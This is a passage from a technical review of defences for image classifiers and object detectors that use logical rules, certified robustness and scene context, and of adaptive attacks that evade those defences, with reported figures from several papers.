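The aware attacker knew both the rules and the network's parameters, so the drop from 98.3% to 60.7% on ANIMALS reflects the combined effect of the two. It doesn't show how much keeping the rules secret would protect the system on its own.

Another attack in the same experiments helps to separate the effect of access to the network from the effect of using the rules. APGD-CE, a standard attack that adjusts its own step size, had no term for the rules in this test. With access to the network, it reduced the same ANIMALS system's accuracy to 66.6%, not much higher than the 60.7% left by the attack that used the rules. Most of the drop therefore came from access to the network.

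The result was more striking for the network with only its last layer retrained, again using rules in both training and rejection. The aware attack reduced accuracy to 56.8%, while APGD-CE reduced it to 47.8% when computed on the real network and 56.0% when computed on a substitute. An attacker with neither the rules nor the parameters therefore did about as well as one with both. Melacci and colleagues attribute the success of APGD-CE to its better optimisation, which produces confident errors in regions where the labels agree with each other.

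An attacker who knows more should never do worse, because they can ignore the extra information. The aware attack was therefore not the strongest available, and its figures probably overstate how well the defence would withstand a better attack, such as APGD-CE with the rule penalty added.

### The number and tightness of rules

Melacci and colleagues removed the ANIMALS rules that mention birds, mammals or both, and retrained the networks. More rules gave better results against the unaware attacker, though even the smallest set helped. Results against the aware attacker showed no clear trend.

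The form of the rules matters as well as their number. "A motorbike has a wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle" is easy to satisfy because one part is enough. If "motorbike" scores 0.9, "wheel" 0.95 and the other parts 0, the penalty is only 0.045. A rule requiring all four parts would give a penalty of 0.9. But photographs often don't show every part of a motorbike, so the stricter rule would also reject many clean pictures.

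In one experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged the rules. In one version, they added four false rules, such as "anything that flies is a mammal". In another, they widened the conclusions of four correct rules, for example from "zebra" to "zebra or tiger". The widened rules remained true but were less informative, and they harmed the classifier more than the false ones did. Rejection helped against the unaware attacker in every version, because the undamaged rules still contributed to the total penalty.

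### Wrong answers that obey every rule

An attacker can still choose any wrong answer the rules allow, and the published rule lists allow many. On CIFAR-100, labelling a rose as a tulip breaks no rule, because both are flowers. The researchers found that successful attacks on this dataset often produced a wrong class and a matching wrong group, which explains the weak detection. In PASCAL-Part, every part listed for a cat is also listed for a dog, so an attacker can change "cat" to "dog" without changing any part labels.

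The ANIMALS rules are more detailed, but they only infer animals from features. Three features together imply a tiger, but no rule requires an ostrich to be a bird. To turn a tiger into an ostrich, an attacker can swap the two animal labels and switch off "tawny". The resulting ostrich is also a carnivorous mammal with hair and black stripes, yet it satisfies all 18 rules. Adding the rule "an ostrich is a bird" would rule out this result, but the attacker could then change the label "mammal" to "bird" and adjust any labels that conflict with it.

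*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) tested how difficult such coordinated changes are. It used its own check, built from WordNet, rather than the system of Melacci and colleagues. WordNet is a public database of English words that records, for example, that a bicycle is a wheeled vehicle. The check raises an alarm if a general label is on while all the specific labels below it are off. An attack that turns off "bicycle" but leaves "wheeled vehicle" on would be detected, unless the picture also contained another wheeled vehicle.

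Their attack finds which other labels must change to keep the whole hierarchy consistent, then flips those labels along with the target and holds the rest fixed. The table shows results for one of their three classifiers, at an l_∞ limit of about one step out of 256. The detection rate is the share of attacks detected among those that fooled the classifier.

| Attack | Detected, Pascal-VOC | Detected, NUS-WIDE |
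|---|---|---|
| Flip the target label only, ignore the rest | 71.9% | 95.2% |
| Flip the target label, hold the rest fixed | 94.9% | 84.2% |
| Flip all labels needed for consistency, ignore the rest | 45.0% | 84.3% |
| Flip all labels needed for consistency, hold the rest fixed | 0% | 0% |

The last attack escaped detection on all three classifiers and both datasets, and it changed the target label in 93% to 100% of images. Knowing the rules was not enough to escape detection, because uncontrolled changes elsewhere in the hierarchy still triggered it. But an attacker who controlled all the labels needed no larger limit than the naive attacker. None of these classifiers had been trained with rule penalties, which might have made the attack harder.

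*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) extends the approach to OpenImages, a dataset with 9,600 labels. With so many labels, holding the others fixed interferes with changing the target label. The newer attack therefore removes the part of each step that would disturb the other labels. It takes its rules for consistency from the label hierarchy published with the dataset.

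### Keeping the rules secret

Melacci and colleagues consider the rules most useful when the attacker doesn't know them, which they expect in many practical settings. Sotgiu's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023), which includes the same method, also reports that detection helps most against an attacker who is unaware of the detector. Both the journal article and its preprint, *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (2020), leave open how hard it would be to infer the rules.

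An attacker could probably work out the rules in these experiments easily, because the ANIMALS rules come from a published benchmark and the CIFAR-100 groups are part of the dataset. Guessing too many rules does the attacker little harm, since obeying an unnecessary one only narrows the choice of wrong answers. Secret rules are also a poor substitute for a cryptographic key, because the owner can replace a leaked key, while the defender can choose different facts to check but can't change the facts themselves.

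In principle, an attacker might not need to know the rules. The check depends only on the network's 33 scores, and most clean pictures of ostriches pass it. If an attacker alters a picture of an albatross until all 33 scores match those of an accepted ostrich picture, the altered picture passes too, whatever the rules are. This could require a larger perturbation than changing one label, and the attacker would need the network or a good substitute for it. Melacci and colleagues also describe a version that shows users only the main labels and hides the rest. To attack that version, someone would first have to guess which hidden labels exist, so hiding the labels may protect the system more than hiding the rules.

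The check has some value even if it isn't secret, because it uses scores that a multi-label network already produces and so requires no extra model and almost no extra computation. It can catch many attacks by people who reuse a standard method without considering the defence, although the APGD-CE results show that some standard methods still evade it.

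## Proofs of robustness for systems that reason with rules

A defence that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a better one, as the rule penalties did against APGD-CE. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a small, stated radius changes the system's answer to a particular input, so it holds even if the attacker knows all the rules and every model's parameters.

The proof shows only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Certified accuracy counts an input only if the answer is correct and the certificate extends to the given radius.

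### Randomised smoothing

The main tool for such proofs is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues applied to large image classifiers in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

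A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the share of copies that receive each answer can change only a little. If the most common answer has a large lead, a small shift can't close the gap. Zhang and colleagues give the l_2 radius within which the answer is safe as

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the probability of the most common answer under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

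Suppose σ is 0.5 and a classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", which gives a radius of 0.64. If rules about cats and dogs correct nine-tenths of the errors, the split becomes 99% and 1%, and the radius grows to 1.16. Knowledge therefore enlarges the radius whenever it makes the answer more consistent under noise.

The KEMLP theorems require the models to err independently even under attack. Smoothing doesn't require this, because p_A and p_B depend only on errors under random noise, which the attacker doesn't choose. The auxiliary models and the main model still have to err on different noisy copies of the input, but the defender can measure that before any attack.

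The system estimates p_A from a sample. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each animal picture and 100,000 of each input in their other experiments. They calculated each radius with 99.9% confidence, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. With 10,000 copies, the certified radius is at most about 3.2σ, even if the system gives the same answer for every copy. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise.

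### Bounding each model separately

*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) studies systems in which several neural networks make predictions (sensing) and a probabilistic model combines them using rules (reasoning). It certifies such a system in two steps. First, an existing method, such as smoothing, bounds how far each network's output can move when the image changes by no more than a given radius. Then a calculation bounds how far the final probability can move if every network's output stays within its bound.

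In this simplified example with invented numbers, a system has one network for "cat", another for "animal", and the rule "a cat is an animal" with weight 1.5. It examines a picture of a car. Suppose no perturbation within the radius can raise the "cat" output above 0.6 or the "animal" output above 0.2. The cat network alone has no certificate, because its bound of 0.6 is more than one half. The rule multiplies the weight of every combination of labels that satisfies it by e^1.5, or about 4.48.

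| Cat | Animal | Probability without the rule | Multiplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.12 | 4.48 | 0.54 |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | 4.48 | 0.36 |
| No | No | 0.32 | 4.48 | 1.43 |

The two "cat" rows have a weight of 1.02 out of 2.81, so the probability of "cat" can't exceed 0.36, and the system has a certificate for "no cat". If the limit on the "animal" output were 0.7 instead of 0.2, the probability of "cat" could reach 0.53 and the certificate would fail. The method assumes that one perturbation can push both networks to their limits at once. If none can, the system is safer than the certificate shows.

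The calculation becomes hard because each further statement doubles the number of rows in the table. Two statements give four rows, and 20 give more than a million. Markov logic networks are one of the models Yang and colleagues consider for the reasoning step. A Markov logic network gives each combination of true and false statements a probability proportional to exp(total weight of the rules that the combination satisfies). To turn these values into probabilities, the system has to divide each one by their sum over all combinations.

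Computing this sum is #P-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast method. Yang and colleagues prove that checking the robustness of the reasoning step is no easier than computing the sum. Their algorithms therefore assume that another procedure can supply the probabilities, and use those probabilities to derive robustness bounds for Markov logic networks and one family of Bayesian networks.

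On pictures of primates, with rules from the hierarchy of species, the researchers report certified robustness above 50% when half of the networks were attacked with an l_2 limit of 0.5. On a task that extracts relations from stock market news, the figure was almost 100% with all the networks under attack, provided that no network's confidence changed by more than 0.5. Both conditions favour the defender. The researchers chose the attacked networks at random, but in a real attack every network receives the same altered picture. A limit on the change in confidence also does not specify how many words the attacker may change in a news item.

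### Certifying the whole system at once

CARE, Zhang and colleagues' system, treats all its networks and rules as one classifier, adds noise to the input and counts the final answers, so it doesn't need a separate bound for each model. The smoothing formula applies to any classifier, so the certificate remains valid even if CARE's reasoning is only approximate.

The reasoning has to be fast because the system repeats it for every noisy copy. KEMLP takes the auxiliary outputs as given and scores only the possible final answers. CARE treats every prediction as uncertain, so its rules can correct "furry" as well as "panda". A prediction with confidence z enters the Markov logic network with weight log(z / (1 − z)), so its probability remains z if no rules apply. In the animal experiment, the 113 auxiliary statements alone have about 10³⁴ possible combinations of true and false values.

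CARE therefore approximates the Markov logic network with a graph convolutional network, a neural network whose nodes stand for statements such as "is a panda" and whose edges join statements that share a rule. Each node starts with a model's confidence, exchanges information with its neighbours and outputs a corrected probability. Computation grows in proportion to the number of edges.

Training alternates between adjusting the graph network to match the probabilities of the Markov logic network and adjusting the rule weights to fit the graph network's outputs, keeping the other fixed each time. The graph network also learns directly from the correct labels, so some of its benefit may come from ordinary pattern recognition on the models' outputs rather than from logic.

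### Rules from attribute lists and WordNet

The animal experiment uses Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animals. The dataset lists which of 85 attributes each animal has, and Zhang and colleagues turned this list into 1,562 rules such as "a raccoon is furry". They also used the word database WordNet to arrange the animals in a tree under 28 broader groups, and added a rule for each group that anything in it must be at least one of its members. For example, a procyonid (a member of the raccoon family) must be a panda or a raccoon.

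That rule is false outside the dataset. The procyonid family has other members, and zoologists now class the giant panda as a bear. The rule works in the experiment because the model that recognises procyonids learned from the same hierarchy. WordNet can supply many rules with little effort, but they only need to match the system's labels, even if they are false in the real world.

The other experiments cover pictures of 50 five-letter words, the 12 types of road sign used for KEMLP, and PDF files that may contain malware. For words, the rules connect each word to its letters (for example, "the word DREAM has D in first position"). For PDFs, the l_0 radius is the number of a file's 3,514 structural features that an attacker may add or remove, and CARE uses a version of smoothing that replaces features at random.

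### Certified accuracy

The next table gives the results that Zhang and colleagues report in their summary. Figures are percentages, and the baselines are smoothed classifiers without rules.

| Task | Rules | Radius | Baseline | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1,590 | l_2, 2.0 | 36.0 | 61.8 |
| Words | 1,050 | l_2, 0.5 | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| Road signs | 58 | l_2, 0.4 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| PDF malware | 40 | l_0, 7 | 22.6 | 54.5 |

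The gain on PDFs is misleading because the paper includes a stronger baseline than the one that scored 22.6%. A multi-task network, which learns to predict the auxiliary features alongside the main label but uses no rules, reached 53.8% at the same radius. CARE beat it there by about four of the 615 test files. The lead was larger at a radius of 5, where CARE certified 77.4% and the multi-task network 72.7%.

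Most of the PDF rules also contain little outside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues selected six features that most malicious files in the dataset have and most clean files lack, and eight with the opposite pattern. The rules based on these features summarise the kind of data the main model already trains on. The 12 rules about the structure of a PDF, such as "a file that contains part of an object contains the object", are closer to outside knowledge.

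### Why the gains differ

The word experiment shows the largest gain because a fixed list of words works like an error-correcting code. Five letters can form almost 12 million strings, but only 50 are on the list. Zhang and colleagues found that any three letters in known positions are enough to identify a word, so any two words on the list differ in at least three positions. If the system misreads one letter, the true word is still the closest match.

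The system can therefore work even when the letter models are quite unreliable. At the lowest noise level, a plain letter classifier was right 72% of the time. If errors on the five letters were independent, it would read at least three correctly in about 86% of words. Before any perturbation, the rules raised whole-word accuracy to 97.0%, from 59.0% for the best baseline. Much of the certified gain therefore comes from a large improvement in ordinary accuracy on a hard reading task. Real road scenes or photographs rarely have such a short and complete list of possibilities.

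Animals have a similar advantage. The attribute labels describe the species, not the picture, so a fox is labeled as having a tail even when the tail is out of view. Each attribute model in effect learns to separate one group of animals from the rest, and the 85 outputs together form a code for the species. Arbitrary groups of animals might provide some of the same protection without expressing any commonsense knowledge, although groups based on visible features are probably easier to learn. The published comparisons don't include arbitrary groups.

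CARE's gain doesn't come merely from using more networks. Zhang and colleagues also tested an ensemble of networks that each name the animal and are combined by a weighted vote. With σ at 0.5, enlarging it from 3 networks to 30 raised its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 only from 46.4% to 48.2%. CARE reached 53.6% with 30 auxiliary models and 66.4% with all of them. Networks with the same task tend to make the same mistakes under noise, while models for "furry" and "lives in water" rely on different features.

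The evidence that logical reasoning is necessary is weaker. When the researchers replaced the graph network with a linear classifier, which adds up all the models' outputs using learned weights, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was at most 36.4%, compared with 61.8% for CARE. But the linear classifier seems to have been badly fitted. With an adversarially trained main model and σ at 1, it was right on 52.8% of unperturbed pictures, while the main model alone was right on 57.2%. It could have matched the main model by giving the other models' outputs zero weight. One set of its results is also identical to the multi-task network's in every column, which suggests a copying error.

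On road signs, the best baseline classified 99.4% of images correctly at radius 0, so CARE had almost no room to improve on it at small radii. This can't explain the results at larger radii, such as 1.2, where CARE certified 51.9% of images and the best baseline certified 51.6%. The number of rules may matter more, since each animal has about 31 attribute rules and each road sign has fewer than four. The images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so heavy noise probably hides a sign's border and digits at the same time.

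### CARE under attack

Zhang and colleagues also tested CARE on images altered by attacks, most of which targeted the main model and ignored the auxiliary models. Under attacks of this kind on animal images, with σ = 1 and an l_2 limit of 3.0, CARE kept 68.6% accuracy, compared with 31.6% for the best baseline.

Another test on words attacked the word model and the five letter models together. With σ at 0.25 and an l_2 limit of 0.4, accuracy was 88.6%, almost the same as the 90.0% under an attack on the word model alone. At a limit of 1.2, accuracy was at most 58.6% under the joint attack, compared with 80.2% under the simpler one. The letter models therefore made attacks harder but didn't remove the threat. The joint attack increased the models' total error without steering the letters towards another word on the list, and it left out the graph network, so a better attack might lower accuracy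 further.

A certificate limits how much further a stronger attack could lower accuracy. For one version of the word system with σ at 0.5, accuracy was 46.2% under the joint attack at a limit of 1.2, and certified accuracy at that radius was 16.2%. Accuracy against the best possible attack lies between these figures, apart from the small chance of error in the certificates. For KEMLP and the rule penalties, only an upper bound is known.

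### Certified sets of labels

COLEP, a system by Kang and colleagues, outputs a set of possible labels, such as "stop or no entry", instead of a single answer. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the set large enough to contain the true label with a chosen probability, here 90%.

Conformal prediction needs a calibration set of labelled images that the classifier did not train on. For each image, it computes a score that is high when the true label fits the classifier's output badly. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st lowest score. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

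The coverage guarantee is that the set contains the new image's true label with a probability of at least 90%, provided the image comes from the same source as the calibration images. This probability is an average over images, so coverage may be lower for some types of sign than for others. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the sets are then larger.

An attack breaks the guarantee because the altered image no longer comes from the same source as the calibration images. Kang and colleagues restore the guarantee by calculating the worst score each calibration image could receive after a perturbation within the radius, then setting the threshold from these scores. The higher threshold admits more labels, which compensates for the attack.

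To find the worst scores, they bound each network's output and then carry the bounds through the rules, as Yang and colleagues did. If a network's average output under noise is g, a perturbation of size δ can't move it outside the range from Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − δ/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + δ/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. When δ/σ is 0.5, the ratio in their certificates, an output of 0.9 stays between 0.78 and 0.96.

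COLEP represents its rules with probabilistic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications that compute the sum over all combinations exactly, in time proportional to the circuit's size. It has separate circuits for different kinds of knowledge, such as the shape, colour and content of road signs, and averages their corrected probabilities, giving more weight to the more accurate circuits. Separating the knowledge keeps each circuit simpler, but no circuit can use another's rules.

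The next table compares COLEP with RSCP, an earlier conformal method that uses smoothing but no rules. The test used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an l_2 limit of 0.25. Smaller prediction sets are more useful as long as coverage is at least 90%.

| Dataset | Labels | RSCP coverage | RSCP set size | COLEP coverage | COLEP set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 12 | 96.8% | 2.36 | 97.0% | 2.13 |
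| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 91.0% | 3.56 | 92.3% | 2.55 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 50 | 92.3% | 5.98 | 95.2% | 4.57 |

Both methods met the target, as the theory requires, and the rules made the sets 10% to 28% smaller. In another test, Kang and colleagues used projected gradient descent to attack COLEP's main and auxiliary models together. COLEP again stayed above 90%, while ordinary conformal prediction, which makes no allowance for attacks, fell below it.

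The sets are often too large to act on. If a car's classifier narrows a sign to two types, the car still needs some other way to choose between them, and a set of four or five animals hardly identifies the animal. The road sign sets were also larger than necessary against this attack. When Kang and colleagues lowered the target to 85%, COLEP's sets shrank to an average of 1.34 labels and still contained the true label 90.5% of the time under projected gradient descent. But the guaranteed coverage is then only 85%, and a stronger attack could reduce actual coverage to that level.

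### Small radii, false rules and computing cost

The certified radii are small. An animal picture in CARE has 150,528 colour values, and an l_2 change of 2.0 spread evenly over them alters each by about 1.3 steps out of 256. If the same change is concentrated, it can raise only four values from zero to their maximum. The radius of 0.4 for road signs is too small to cover one black pixel turning white, which is a change of 1.73. None of these certificates covers the stickers on the stop sign, a bag over it or a shift of the whole picture.

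Accuracy can fall sharply outside the certified radius. With σ at 0.25, CARE recognised 96.6% of unaltered animal pictures. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps (an l_∞ limit) cut this to 3.4%, even though it targeted only the main model. Over one of these pictures, such a change can have an l_2 norm of about 12, far larger than any radius that CARE certified in the experiments.

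False rules can make the certificates useless or harmful without invalidating them. Kang and colleagues give "speed limit signs are square" as an example of a rule for their German road signs, but German speed limit signs are round. If their system contained that rule, the coverage guarantee would still hold, because calibration on labelled images would reveal the errors and enlarge the sets. A certificate for a single answer isn't corrected this way, so a system with the rule that stop signs are octagonal could reject a triangular Japanese stop sign and certify the wrong answer. COLEP's calibration wouldn't correct this error either unless its images included Japanese signs.

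Kang and colleagues expect application experts to write some of the rules, even when knowledge graphs or class hierarchies provide a starting point. They set every rule weight to 1.5 in their experiments, but in their stop sign example the octagon rule needs a weight of about 2.2 to correct the error.

The reasoning adds little time. One pass through COLEP on animal pictures took 35.6 milliseconds with the auxiliary networks running in parallel, compared with 35.2 for a single standard network. Certification takes much longer because the networks must process many noisy copies of each image. At 35.6 milliseconds each, 100,000 passes run one after another would take about an hour, although a computer can process many copies together. For one animal picture, CARE sends 10,000 copies through the main model and 85 attribute models, for a total of at least 860,000 network evaluations. COLEP can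 calculate its worst-case scores in advance, during calibration, but it still has to average the networks' outputs over many noisy copies of each new image, and a car approaching a sign has only a few seconds to do that.

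## Checking whether the objects in a scene belong together

The certified systems mostly use facts about a single object, such as the letters in a word or the attributes of an animal. Facts about whole scenes can also expose an attack. Boats rarely appear beside traffic lights, so a system that reports the two together has probably made a mistake. This check suits object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it.

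This check is useful because it relies on evidence elsewhere in the picture, which an attack on one object may leave intact. For example, stickers that make the main model misread a stop sign don't alter the nearby zebra crossing or cars, which may still be evidence against its answer.

Some systems get this knowledge by counting which labels appear together in annotated photographs. These are often the same photographs that trained the main model, and then the check makes existing information explicit but adds little from outside. Other systems import relations from a commonsense database such as ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts (for example, that a cat has a tail) contributed by many people.

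### A boat and a bus

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 scenes with both a car and a traffic light. A boat also appears in 2 of them and a bus in 150. A check that flags any object found in fewer than 1% of such scenes will flag a boat (0.2%) and accept a bus (15%). An attacker can therefore pass off an altered lorry in such a scene as a bus but not as a boat.

An attacker who still wants the system to detect a boat has to change how it labels other objects in the scene too. If the traffic light is labelled a person, the detected objects are a boat, a car and a person, which could be a harbour car park. Both changes now have to work for the attack to succeed. If each change works 90% of the time, independently of the others, two will both work 81% of the time and five will all work 59% of the time. The check therefore limits which wrong answers an attacker can choose and makes some of the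 remaining ones harder to produce.

This check gives little protection against an attacker who makes an object disappear. If the detector misses a pedestrian but still reports a car and a traffic light, nothing about that list is unusual.

### Context learned from a detector's features

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a context check called SCEME for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that works in two stages. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second labels each region. SCEME connects every region to every other region and to an extra node that represents the whole scene. These connections carry four kinds of context:

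- Regions that cover the same object should have the same label.
- Objects that appear together tend to have typical relative positions and sizes.
- Objects tend to appear against certain backgrounds.
- Objects tend to suit the scene as a whole.

Each region starts with a list of numbers that describes its appearance. It then receives messages from the other regions and from the scene. A small network called a gated recurrent unit combines each message with the region's own description, using gates that set how much of the old description to keep and how much of the message to let in. SCEME stores the appearance numbers and the gate values together as the region's context profile. The profile records how the surroundings changed the region's description, but it contains no readable facts such as "boats float on water".

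SCEME then uses one auto-encoder for each class of object, trained without adversarial inputs. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. The auto-encoder for cars is trained on the profiles of regions labelled "car" in clean images, so it rebuilds similar profiles well and others badly. If an attacker makes the detector label a stop sign as a car, SCEME passes the stop sign's profile to the car auto-encoder. The difference between the original and rebuilt profiles, called the reconstruction error, should be large, and SCEME raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

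Li and colleagues tested SCEME on two collections of photographs. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes and an average of 2.3 objects per image, and MS COCO has 80 classes and an average of 7.7. The attacks tried to give an object the wrong label, hide it, or make a non-existent object appear. Each attack used either faint digital noise or a sticker-like pattern that the researchers added digitally. The table gives the ROC-AUC for the full system and for a version whose auto-encoders received only the appearance numbers.

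| Attack | VOC, appearance only | VOC, full | COCO, appearance only | COCO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, wrong label | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Noise, hiding | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Noise, appearing | 0.828 | 0.869 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Stickers, wrong label | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Stickers, hiding | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Stickers, appearing | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

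The full system scored above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests. Feature Squeezing, a detector that uses no context, scored between 0.54 and 0.78. It checks whether the answer changes when the image is smoothed or loses colour detail.

The attacker in these tests knew the main model's parameters and training data but ignored SCEME when computing the perturbation.

### How much of the result comes from context

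Much of SCEME's success seems to come from appearance. The version without gate values scored between 0.81 and 0.98, although its appearance numbers contain some context because a deep network's description of a region also draws on the pixels around it. SCEME also worked well on images with only one object, where it could not compare that object with others. For wrong labels caused by noise, its ROC-AUC on COCO was 0.976 on images with one object and 0.965 on images with six.

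Li and colleagues also tested a simpler check based only on how often labels appear together. Against wrong labels, it scored 0.675 and 0.810 on VOC and 0.605 and 0.546 on COCO. So although the example of the boat beside the traffic light explains the idea well, it poorly describes what made SCEME effective.

Context helped more when the system was allowed fewer false alarms. The researchers altered 1,000 stop signs from COCO so that the detector mislabelled them all. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, SCEME caught 54% of them, while the appearance-only version caught 33%. At a rate of 10%, they caught 93% and 91%.

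These rates are per region, and an image has many regions. If each clean image has 20 regions and their errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per region causes alarms in 2% of clean images, and a rate of 1% causes alarms in 18%.

The stop sign test was also easier than the example that motivates it. Li and colleagues argue that a speed limit sign would look out of place at a junction, but COCO has no label for speed limit signs. Their COCO experiments covered eleven object classes, chosen mostly because they had enough training data. These included bowl, dining table and giraffe, and a giraffe is much more suspicious at a junction than a speed limit sign.

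### Checking only the list of labels

A later system from the same group shows more clearly how much co-occurrence helps, because it never receives the pixels. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides the picture into a three-by-three grid and lists each detected object with its cell, such as "bus, cell 5". Its model, SCENE-BERT, learns to predict a missing item from the others. To check a picture, it hides each object in turn and records how plausible the detector's label is given the rest. The least plausible object determines the picture's score.

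SCENE-BERT is designed like a language model but learns from the labels in VOC and COCO instead of ordinary text. Its vocabulary for VOC has 180 entries, one for each combination of 20 classes and nine cells. Because its only input is a list of objects, it can check different detectors without retraining.

With Faster R-CNN as the main model, SCENE-BERT detected wrong labels with a ROC-AUC of 0.88 on VOC and 0.84 on COCO, and appearing objects with 0.88 and 0.85. It did worse on hidden objects, scoring 0.74 on VOC and 0.55 on COCO, where Feature Squeezing reached 0.74. Yin and colleagues explain that COCO pictures contain many objects, so removing one barely changes how consistent the list is. They left out pictures with a single object, which provide no context to check.

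These figures show that checking which objects appear together, and roughly where, can expose many careless attacks but offers little protection when the danger is a missed pedestrian or stop sign.

### Commonsense relations between objects

*LOGICDEF* (Yang, Kerce and Fekri, 2022) describes a picture with a scene graph, in which the nodes are objects and the edges are human-readable relations such as "has", "on" and "near". If an attacker makes the classifier label a train as a cat, the graph may still show that the supposed cat has a door and stands on tracks. LogicDef uses such relations to correct the label as well as to detect the attack.

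LogicDef learns most of its rules by applying inductive logic programming to the scene graphs of training images. One rule, with a confidence of 0.94, is that something with an engine is an aeroplane. The confidence is the rule's precision, which is the share of cases meeting the condition where the conclusion is also true.

Another 297 rules come from ConceptNet. Yang and colleagues turned each of its statements about what objects have into a pair of rules. For example, "a cat has a tail" becomes "something that has a tail is a cat" and "something that is part of a cat is a tail". Neither rule follows from the original statement, because dogs also have tails and cats also have paws. ConceptNet mostly lists typical features of a class, but to correct a label LogicDef needs features that distinguish the class from others.

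The system compensates by adding up evidence from several rules. The final score for a class is

classifier's probability × exp(20 × total confidence of the satisfied rules for that class).

Because of the factor of 20, a single satisfied rule can override a confident classifier. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "train" a probability of one in a million. A satisfied rule for "train" with confidence 0.9 multiplies the "train" figure by about 66 million, so "train" wins unless a rule for "cat" is also satisfied.

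Because weak rules can cause errors, LogicDef first restricts the choice to the 15 classes closest to the object in the classifier's internal representation. This removes "bird" as an alternative to "aeroplane" when the graph shows only wings and a tail. But the rules can't restore the correct class if the attack has moved the object's representation so far that this class is no longer among the 15.

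### What ConceptNet adds

The researchers tested LogicDef on 150 object classes and 50 relations from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked objects and their relations. For each object, they computed an adversarial patch covering up to a fifth of the object's bounding box. The table gives the percentage of attacked objects that LogicDef labelled correctly when it used relations from either a neural network or human annotators.

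| Rules | Relations from a network | Relations from people |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet only | 29.5 | 31.3 |
| Mined only | 31.4 | 33.6 |
| Both | 31.6 | 34.9 |

An adversarially trained classifier scored 15.2% under the same attack. The ordinary classifier scored 36.1% on clean images, which is low because the task has 150 classes and many annotation errors.

ConceptNet was useful alone, but adding it to the mined rules raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points when the relations came from a network and 1.3 points when they came from people. Its hierarchy of classes helped more when training examples were scarce. LogicDef can use the hierarchy to learn rules for "animal" first and then refine them for "cat". With network relations, this raised the accuracy of the mined rules from 19.5% to 23.1% at 50 examples per class, but by only 0.6 points at 500. A commonsense database therefore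 seems most useful when there are few annotated scenes to learn from.

The paper's main claim is that LogicDef keeps 97% of clean accuracy, or 86% with ConceptNet alone. Both figures depend on relations supplied by people, which a working system would not have. When a network supplies the relations instead, the figures fall to about 88% and 82%.

Even these percentages are hard to interpret as robustness, because the rules also add information unrelated to the attack. The ordinary classifier recognised 63.9% of clean buildings, while LogicDef with both sets of rules and human relations recognised 80.4% of attacked ones. Measuring the damage done by the attack would require comparing LogicDef's results on attacked and clean images, but the published table doesn't include its results on clean images.

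The attack also targeted only one object's label. Yang and colleagues gave the system correct boxes around all the objects and assumed that nobody was deliberately attacking the scene graph. An attacker who also altered the door and the tracks could remove the evidence that the object is a train, but the experiments didn't include such an attack.

### Attacks that include the context check

Several of the researchers who built SCEME later attacked it. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) searched for a perturbation that makes the detector produce the attacker's chosen output while giving every region a context profile that its auto-encoder can reconstruct. They could do this because neural networks both compute and reconstruct the profiles, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the results.

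SCEME's threshold was set to flag 10% of clean images. The next table gives the percentage of attempts that both fooled the detector and passed the check, which is the product of the two rates in the paper. All attacks could change each pixel value by at most 10 steps out of 256 (an l_∞ limit).

| Aim | VOC, ignoring context | VOC, using context | COCO, ignoring context | COCO, using context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
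| Wrong label | 19 | 80 | 11 | 73 |
| Hiding | 30 | 86 | 11 | 69 |
| Appearing | 39 | 66 | 15 | 57 |

Without a context check, the ordinary attack produced the wrong label in 97% of VOC attempts and 93% of COCO attempts. SCEME cut these rates to 19% and 11% when the attacker ignored it, but only to 80% and 73% when the attacker planned for it. The attacker's task was also harder than necessary, because the researchers picked each wrong label at random, while a real attacker could often choose one that suits the scene.

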